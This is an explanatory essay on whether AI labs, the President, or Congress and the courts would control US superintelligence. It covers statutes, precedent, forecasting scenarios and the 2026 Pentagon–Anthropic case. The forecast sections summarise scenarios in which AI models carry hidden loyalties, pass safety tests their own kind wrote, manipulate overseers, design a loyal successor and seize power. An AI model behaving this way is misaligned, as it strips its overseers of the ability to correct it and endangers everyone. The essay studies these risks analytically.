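# Who would control superintelligence in the United States: the AI companies, the President, or Congress and the courts

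## What control means, and what US law and the atomic precedent say

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In the United States, private companies are trying to build it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier labs, whose models lead the field. If one succeeds, somebody will decide what the AI does, who may use it and whether it stays on. Forecasters, lawyers, national-security analysts, executives and politicians disagree about who that will be. Some expect the company to keep control, some expect the President to take it, and others look to Congress and the courts to hold both in check. People in this debate often move from predicting an outcome to recommending it, but the two need separate arguments.

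"Control" covers at least four powers, and different people can hold them:

1. Holding the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and the computers that run them. By default the lab has both, though it often rents the computers from a cloud company.
2. Giving the AI its instructions, first through training and then through orders to the finished model. The lab does this too. Its customers give orders within limits the lab sets.
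3. Stopping training or use. The lab can do so whenever it likes. The President and federal agencies need a law behind them, and a judge needs a case.
4. Reviewing or removing whoever does any of the above. A lab's board can fire its chief executive. Congress can investigate, legislate, withhold money and impeach, and judges can strike down an order.

So the President starts with little direct power over a private lab. Without a statute or an emergency to invoke, the President's influence comes mostly from the government being a large customer.

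Each power also comes in two forms. *Legal authority* is the right under law to give an order about an AI system. *Effective control* is the practical ability to decide what the system does, whether or not the law allows it. Someone can have either one without the other. A President might win a lawsuit over a model but lack the engineers who know how to run it, and a lab might lose its right to run a model but keep running it for weeks during an appeal.

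The dispute over who would control a superintelligence assumes that it would obey someone. If it ignored its instructions, nobody would control it, and perhaps nobody could stop it.

### The steel mills

No President has tried to seize an AI lab, so no court has ruled on whether one can. The closest guide is the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it began, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, but an appeals court put the order on hold the same day, so the government kept the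 mills until the Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3 on June 2.

Justice Black's opinion for the Court is strict. The power to give such an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and Black found it in neither. Lawyers lean more on Justice Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential acts by where Congress stands:

- If Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its maximum. Anyone attacking the order carries a heavy burden.
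- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President can rely only on the office's own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight." Events will probably matter more there than legal theory.
- If the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb." The order survives only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's reach.

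Jackson placed Truman's order in the category where presidential power is at its "lowest ebb," even though no statute forbade seizing steel mills. Congress had set out three procedures for roughly this kind of crisis, and the seizure followed none of them. The government's lawyers dismissed one as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." In 1947 Congress had also voted down a proposal to give Presidents a seizure power for labor disputes.

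*Youngstown* protects a lab less than its reputation suggests. Justice Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had prescribed procedures. Without them, Clark thought, the President's power "depends upon the gravity of the situation confronting the nation." Justice Burton left open whether a President could act alone when an invasion or attack was imminent. The three dissenters would have let Truman keep the mills. Five of the nine justices therefore left room for a President to act without a statute in a grave enough emergency. A President who believed a rival country was weeks from superintelligence would claim that kind of emergency.

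### What the statutes allow

Much depends on what Congress has already authorized. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) lists the Defense Production Act, the export-control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising legal tools.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 statute that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) analyzed its powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, while the Pentagon was threatening to use them. A priority order requires a lab to serve the government before other customers. Agencies issue these orders routinely, including for software. The President can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on such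 conditions as the President thinks necessary. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. A separate part of the Act covers demands for information. President Biden used it, in an order since rescinded, to make labs report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights.

How much the government can compel depends on whether it is asking for something the lab already makes. It has a strong legal case for demanding priority access to an existing model. Its case for demanding the same model without the lab's usage restrictions is less clear, because the government would describe that as the same product on new terms, while the lab would say it sells that product to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government here. An order to retrain a model and remove its safeguards looks much more like a demand for a new product,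 and it also raises an unsettled free-speech question. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

The DPA lets the government direct companies, but it no longer includes a general power to take property. The original Act had that power, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

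The DPA also depends on short extensions. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November through January 30, 2026. A defense bill then extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft portion of a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiration date to December 11. The stopgap became law on September 2. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported that President Trump invoked the DPA on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, so the Act was evidently still in force after September 30. As of early December 2026, it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again. A pending bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research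 Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), from 1977, has no expiry date. To use it, a President must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The President can then block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property, but only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act suits an order cutting off a lab's foreign customers, but it is a poor basis for an order to an American company about its own weights, although foreign shareholders might give the government's lawyers an argument. The legal publication Lawfare shortlisted IEEPA as a possible way for a President to force labs to submit models for vetting, then dismissed it.

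In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the words "regulate" and "importation," which are sixteen words apart in IEEPA, do not give the President the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a President who claims vast power must point to clear authorization from Congress, and he rejected an exception for emergencies. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. Rozenshtein credits the doctrine with striking down the tariffs, which slightly overstates its role, and expects it to count against stretching the DPA too.

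Tariffs are also taxes, and the Constitution gives taxation to Congress alone. So the ruling makes it harder for a President to claim a new kind of power from a general word in a statute. It is less of an obstacle where Congress has already named the power, as it did with compelled contracts in the DPA.

Two older laws still allow seizure. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* (2019), part of the military draft law, lets the President order articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission, and take over the plant of a company that fails to deliver. The Code's *Industrial mobilization* section lets the President seize manufacturing plants "in time of war or when war is imminent." Both laws are about plants and materials, so government lawyers would have to argue that a data center is a plant and that a model's weights are a material.

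The government has found it easier to stop a model than to take control of one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it, under export-control law, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless." Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so an order that covered only foreign nationals shut the models down for everyone (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

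### A President asks for the weights

Suppose a President orders a lab to copy its most capable model onto government computers by Friday.

Congress has not passed a law that lets the President take custody of any model above some threshold of danger. If it did, a President acting under that law would have Jackson's strong presumption in the government's favor. The lab would probably end up arguing about price, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A President acting today would cite the DPA, and the fight would be over whether the DPA covers the order at all. If the lab sells access to the model but has never sold the weights, the order looks like a demand for a new product. The lab could also argue that Congress dropped the requisition power in 1953.

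If the President had no statute to cite and relied only on the Constitution and the emergency, the case would fall in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. A great deal would then depend on how grave the judges thought the danger was. The lab's best argument would be that Congress has not been silent, because it wrote seizure laws for factories, attached conditions to them, and let the broadest one lapse. A similar argument defeated President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952.

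Finally, suppose Congress has forbidden it by barring agencies from taking model weights without a warrant. The lab would very likely win, because the President would have to show that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's power. Jackson was willing to grant Presidents exclusive command of the armed forces, but not to extend that command to private industry at home.

The lab may win in court too late to stop the government from copying its weights. Rozenshtein expects a lab that resists a formal DPA order to comply under protest, since refusal carries criminal penalties, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Complying first and suing later was tolerable for the steel companies because the government could return their mills. If the government returned a disk of model weights, nobody outside could be sure it hadn't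 kept a copy. So the lab would need a restraining order before Friday, or a judge willing to hold the weights in escrow. Otherwise, it could protect them only by refusing the order and risking prosecution.

The government would also find it hard to run a lab it took over, because much of what makes a lab productive is in its employees' heads. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, lists this "tacit knowledge" alongside coercion as a subject the question raises. Truman got around the problem by leaving the steel executives in place, which works as long as they cooperate, but a lab's engineers can quit.

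### The bomb

Congress has changed who controls a dangerous technology before, with atomic energy after World War II. That precedent is more useful for thinking about control than the wartime bomb program, which people have in mind when they call for a Manhattan Project for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people).

The Army ran the wartime atomic project, and in 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have kept a major role for military officers in atomic policy. Many of the project's scientists opposed it, and a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. On January 1, 1947, the commission took over the Army's laboratories, plants and bombs. It also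 owned the country's fissionable material (the fuel for bombs and reactors), which private parties could not legally own. To review the commission's work, the Act set up a standing Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," including about secret matters.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to build and own civilian reactors under license, although the government kept title to the fuel for another decade. It also allowed the United States to share more information with allies. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

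Neither Act gave the commission or the committee a vote on using the bomb. On August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be used without his express authority. The 1946 Act let the President direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. In 1948 Truman refused the military's request for custody, and a National Security Council policy that year left the decision on use to the President. The President's constitutional authority for this came from his role as Commander in Chief. Even Jackson, who voted against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, accepted the President's "exclusive function to command the instruments of national force" against the outside world. Civilian control of the bomb therefore meant control by the President alone. For a few years, separate custody restrained the military, because the generals had to ask for the weapons.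 That restraint weakened during the 1950s as Presidents moved most of the stockpile into military hands.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb, and Congress was moving public property from one agency to another, but frontier models belong to companies whose shareholders would sue if the government took them. Bomb fuel is scarce and takes enormous plants to make, so owning all of it gave the government real control. Model weights are a file that can be copied, so an AI commission could own the official copy and never learn of a second one, which is a reason to watch the computers at least as closely as the weights. Congress could outlaw private ownership in 1946 because almost no private business yet depended on fission. Businesses already use the labs' models for ordinary work, so a custody law would have to separate dangerous uses from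 everyday ones, which may involve the same model.

The atomic precedent is also of little help on who gives the instructions. If a President uses a nuclear weapon, the whole world knows. But a lab can use a model internally without releasing it, which is called internal deployment, and a government with its own copy could do the same. Either could give the system thousands of orders a day that no outsider sees. A congressional committee would have to read those orders to keep track of a superintelligence, whereas it can keep track of warheads by asking for a count.

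## Forecasts of who would take control, 2024 and 2025

Under the law, much depends on how frightened a President is and how fast a lab can get to court. In 2024 and 2025, several writers tried to predict what would happen in practice. Their forecasts lay out specific sequences of events, so a reader can pick out the weak steps, but they are arguments and stories, not evidence of how a President or a lab chief will behave.

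### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by 2030. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, and not necessarily a literal nationalization. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

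Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, but much of the chapter is a case for wanting the project:

1. A private lab can't protect its weights from an all-out Chinese espionage campaign. That would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defense of the data centers, much of which only the government can provide. He thinks security alone is enough to justify the project.
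2. Superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and no chief executive or nonprofit board should command it. A chief executive who did might be able to overthrow the government.
3. The constitutional chain of command is a better holder. Courts, laws, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested."

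The first two steps are plausible. The third assumes that a secret project run by the executive branch would inherit the checks that restrain the rest of the government, but most of those checks work only if somebody outside the project knows what is going on. Courts can act only if someone sues, and labs that had merged by contract would have little reason to. Congress can't oversee a project it doesn't know about, and Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests Senate confirmation for the new project's key officials, but senators would question each official once and wouldn't see the orders that official later gave to the AI. His security measures would weaken oversight further, because the vetting and monitoring used to catch spies would also catch whistleblowers.

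Automation weakens the check on the generals that Aschenbrenner describes. In another footnote, he says an AI company's chief executive could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A President whose officials and soldiers were AI systems could do the same. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that institutions often obey the law because their employees might refuse an order or leak it, and that most soldiers would never fire on civilians. A fully automated government would have no human employees or soldiers to refuse orders or leak them.

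Aschenbrenner may be right that the government would be a better choice than a company to control superintelligence, because a President would still face elections, term limits and impeachment, which a company's chief executive does not. But he relies on the record of a government staffed by people, which is little evidence of how a government run with obedient AI would behave. Whether the project he proposes would keep any real checks depends on details he mostly leaves open, such as whether a congressional committee could read the AI's instructions.

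So far, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. Dubach checked them in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track. But the labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act for a government AI project. This counts against his political forecast, but some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so it could still come true.

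### A Manhattan Project for AGI, and the replies

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed giving the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, funding leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and assigning the Pentagon's top priority rating to the supplies they would need. The commission didn't say who would command the AGI, but by default it would be the President, since the executive branch would hold the contracts.

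Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China has a strong motive to attack before the United States builds it, and both countries have a strong motive to skimp on safety. Whoever commands the winning system would also gain a decisive advantage over everyone at home, including Congress and the voters, so a project meant to protect liberal democracy might end it. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, because each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their case therefore depends on verification, since a government that thinks its rival can hide a data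 center will race anyway.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also opposes a Manhattan Project. It argues that a huge desert facility would be easy to spot and that China would treat it as a bid for domination. The three expect rival states to sabotage any such attempt, first by hacking and in the extreme by bombing data centers, and think the threat could deter everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If they're right, foreign governments also hold one of the powers that make up control, which is the ability to stop a training run. The threat works only if a rival can see the project and hit it in time, which is harder when the work is spread over ordinary commercial data centers.

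Neither of these replies settles who should be in charge inside the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) comes closer. The report, by two national-security analysts, has a chapter on the chain of command in its part on controlling AI, and a separate, much shorter chapter on who should own the project. They were right to separate the two, because oversight depends more on the rules for giving and approving orders than on who owns the project. The government could own every chip and still let one official give the orders, and a privately owned project could require a cleared outsider to approve each dangerous use.

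### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) gives the most detailed story of how control might pass from a company to the government. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered it as a prediction, not a recommendation. They said 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, though their median guesses were somewhat later.

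The story follows a fictional leading lab called OpenBrain. Its leaders keep their strongest models for internal use and brief the White House early, because the executive branch is effectively the only actor that can stop them. In February 2027, a staffer gives the President options as far-reaching as full nationalization. The President's advisers, who come from the tech industry, warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," and the President settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. China steals the model anyway, so the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Rival labs ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the President's support.

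In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Instead it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Because the committee was created by contract, not by statute, Congress has no vote on who joins it. OpenBrain's safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring while the work continues at nearly full speed.

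The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members switching sides would change the outcome.

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any human and shows the committee whatever evidence will win its trust. By 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the people in charge almost always accept its recommendations. They still have legal authority but have lost effective control, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

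In the slowdown ending, humans stay in charge, though not many of them. The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five top trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. *AI 2027* is specific about its rules:

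- The full committee has to approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals.
- An order formally approved by the committee outranks an order from any one leader.
- Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so no member can secretly use it to plot against the others.

These rules restrain committee members from acting against each other but do very little for outsiders. In the 2028 campaign, the opposition candidate says Congress should control the AI. The Vice President answers that Congress would be "much too slow," and wins the election easily. The committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of whistleblowers. AI 2027 doubts that this arrangement can last. It expects the committee either to give up its power or to use the AI to end democracy, and treats both as plausible. It suggests that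 Congress could do little against a united committee that commanded all the AIs, but could have real influence if the committee split.

Congress's other achievement in the slowdown ending is a few payments to displaced workers. The courts do nothing, which seems the weakest part of the story. In the story, the Defense Production Act order survives because the rival companies' leaders get seats in the merged project, accept token payments for their computers and don't sue. In 1952 the steel companies sued and won. A single unhappy company could bring a lawsuit, and shareholders who had received token payments might also have claims.

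AI 2027 makes a better case on Congress. Lawmakers took about ten months to pass the Atomic Energy Act, and in the scenario's slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives six months after the committee first meets. On that schedule, Congress could affect the outcome only if it had passed a law beforehand.

### Plan A and the argument over a takeover

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, describing what it wanted to happen. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the proposal Plan A and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%.

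Plan A replaces the small committee with many competing companies and a public that can inspect them. Existing labs keep training models in monitored data centers, and companies in several countries reach similar levels. They publish how they train their AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Axios in *First look* that they would share "everything but the model weights." Outsiders could then check whether a company had built in a bias or a hidden loyalty. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, describes the last stage. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that the AIs are trustworthy, the AIs get the final say over things like nuclear weapons. The President still makes policy, but if someone attempts a coup, the AIs refuse to go along. This would give a veto to something other than the companies, the President,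 or Congress, and it would be safe only if the researchers were right to trust the AIs.

One commenter on the group's announcement asked why no version of the plan had the government take over the companies. This was the bluntest case for nationalization in the exchange, though it was partly a prediction that voters' dislike of AI companies will lead candidates to compete to sound tough, and that a takeover "simply outflanks anything else." The commenter also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, or that a deal with China could work if it did. They cited the Defense Production Act as sufficient authority. That is too confident now that the Act's seizure power has lapsed, but a Congress facing those voters could restore it.

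Kokotajlo argues against putting everything under one owner. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he objects to a few giant AI workforces under "a few CEOs, or maybe one president." He says that if only the government can inspect a lab, the public has to trust the government instead of the lab, and a President could secretly order the AIs to be loyal in a constitutional crisis. He also responds to the point about China. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while everyone checks the results, which doesn't require governments to own the companies.

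Kokotajlo doesn't think transparency would be enough to stop a President who was set on becoming a dictator. In a discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A likewise accepted that the two governments could start with it and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but replied that the rival plans have the same problem.

### How a small group could seize power

Kokotajlo's worry about secret loyalty orders has a fuller treatment in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody seizes a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that need in three ways:

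- A leader replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader.
- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve everyone.
- A small group has exclusive access to the best models, and so to better weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy than anyone who might resist.

A President could go far toward taking control with AI that is openly loyal to the President. The President already commands the armed forces and runs the agencies, so replacing staff with AI that follows the chain of command would look like an efficiency drive. A contract with the leading lab would give the White House a better model than Congress, the courts or the opposition could use. The President would then ask it which emergency to declare and which officials to remove. If a judge ordered a halt, the staff who once had to choose between the judge and the President would be gone,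 and the AI systems that replaced them would obey the President.

A lab chief has no army and would have to rely on AI models that are secretly loyal. In this scenario, the chief orders the lab's current models, which by then do most of the research, to build that loyalty into the next generation. *AI 2027* describes a similar case and says the order would probably be legal, so models trained to follow the law might carry it out. The company then sells the new models to the military and to government agencies. Safety tests don't detect the loyalty, since the lab's own models wrote many of them. Once enough weapons and government offices depend on the new models, the chief can use them to take control. One honest auditor could expose the plan, and it may also fail if the military bought models from a competitor as well.

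Davidson and colleagues want labs and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with coups, and to build those rules into the models, including by training AI to follow the law. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, shared access to powerful capabilities across several institutions, and military systems that no single person controls. *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could stay out of a truly ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers.

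Some of these safeguards have drawbacks. Giving more institutions access to a dangerous model gives spies more places to steal it from, which was Aschenbrenner's reason for restricting access. An AI army that stays neutral in a crisis helps whoever already holds the capital, unless enough human soldiers remain to affect the outcome.

The coup argument also assumes that one group is well ahead and that its AI obeys it. If several labs are a few months apart, no one has exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues reply that once AI automates AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. Kokotajlo questions whether the AI would obey, since he thinks that under racing conditions humans are more likely than not to lose control of it altogether. If that happened, anyone who used the AI to seize power would be handing that power to the AI.

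### When governments stop needing people

A country could also lose its checks on power without anybody plotting. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. As AI takes over these roles, officials and executives who ignore the public face fewer consequences. Each replacement can make sense on its own. Companies that grow rich on AI can also lobby for rules that favor more AI, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to listen.

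Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025). Rulers who get their money from oil have less reason to educate their citizens or bargain with them over taxes, and many oil-rich states are poor and repressive. Drago and Laine argue that a government that got its money from AI would have the same incentives. In Kokotajlo's version, such a government might come to see its citizens as "just mouths to feed."

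If they're right, it may not matter much in the long run whether the company or the President wins the first struggle. Congress could keep its formal powers and the courts could stay open, but strikes, tax revolts and refusals to enlist would no longer threaten anyone. People could still vote, but they would have lost most of their power to punish anyone who ignored their votes.

Norway is the obvious counterexample, though only a partial one. It already had a strong parliament and independent courts when it found oil in 1969, and it became rich without becoming a dictatorship. The argument is that a country can keep its rules if it writes them before the money arrives. But Norway's government still needed its citizens to staff its hospitals and serve in its army, so it never faced the full problem of a government that can do without its citizens.

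## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and what the courts allowed, 2026

Forecasters in 2024 and 2025 had to guess how a President and an AI lab would behave in a dispute. In early 2026 a real dispute arose, over AI well short of superintelligence. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions.

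### Two exceptions and two threats

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

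In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. A promise to stay within the law would not have resolved its objection on surveillance, which was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address."

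Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk. That designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in the Pentagon's systems and the second that it was too important to do without.

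Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." But he said that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values, that some uses are beyond what the technology can do safely, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this account, Anthropic was claiming a supplier's right to turn down work. The Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic wanted more is the account of Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company. He said its leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander could fairly object to having to do that during an operation.

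On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, rent Anthropic the computers that run its models, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, could have cut off Anthropic's access to them.

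Afterward, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

### What the two courts decided

Hegseth's determination rested on two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic could challenge the first in an ordinary district court, but only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under the second, so Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin blocked the measures before her. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under § 4713. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic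 PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings went the same way.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 designation |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the Pentagon follow the statute? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No violation |
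| Due process | Violated, because Anthropic had no notice beforehand | No violation, because notice came promptly and Anthropic could then respond |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly everything | The government won, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Yet the limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a punishment, the government has to prove it would have done the same anyway, and Lin held that it had failed to do so.

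She also held that § 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system, is aimed at covert acts and doesn't apply to an open argument over contract terms. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

The due process ruling depended on a factual error in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. Anthropic could have explained this if it had been asked. In court the government dropped the point and argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged before delivery.

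Anthropic lost its claim that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the President power to order every agency to stop using its products. Truman lost *Youngstown* on the same argument. Lin replied that a President who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had cited procurement laws only "in passing." Her ruling therefore restricts the reasons and procedures a President can use to punish a supplier, but leaves the Pentagon free to buy from another company. If Trump and Hegseth had quietly let the contracts end, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

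In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began by describing how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to Katsas, these restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. One refusal that the government relied on in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

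Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow, with no bad motive required, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more AI regulation.

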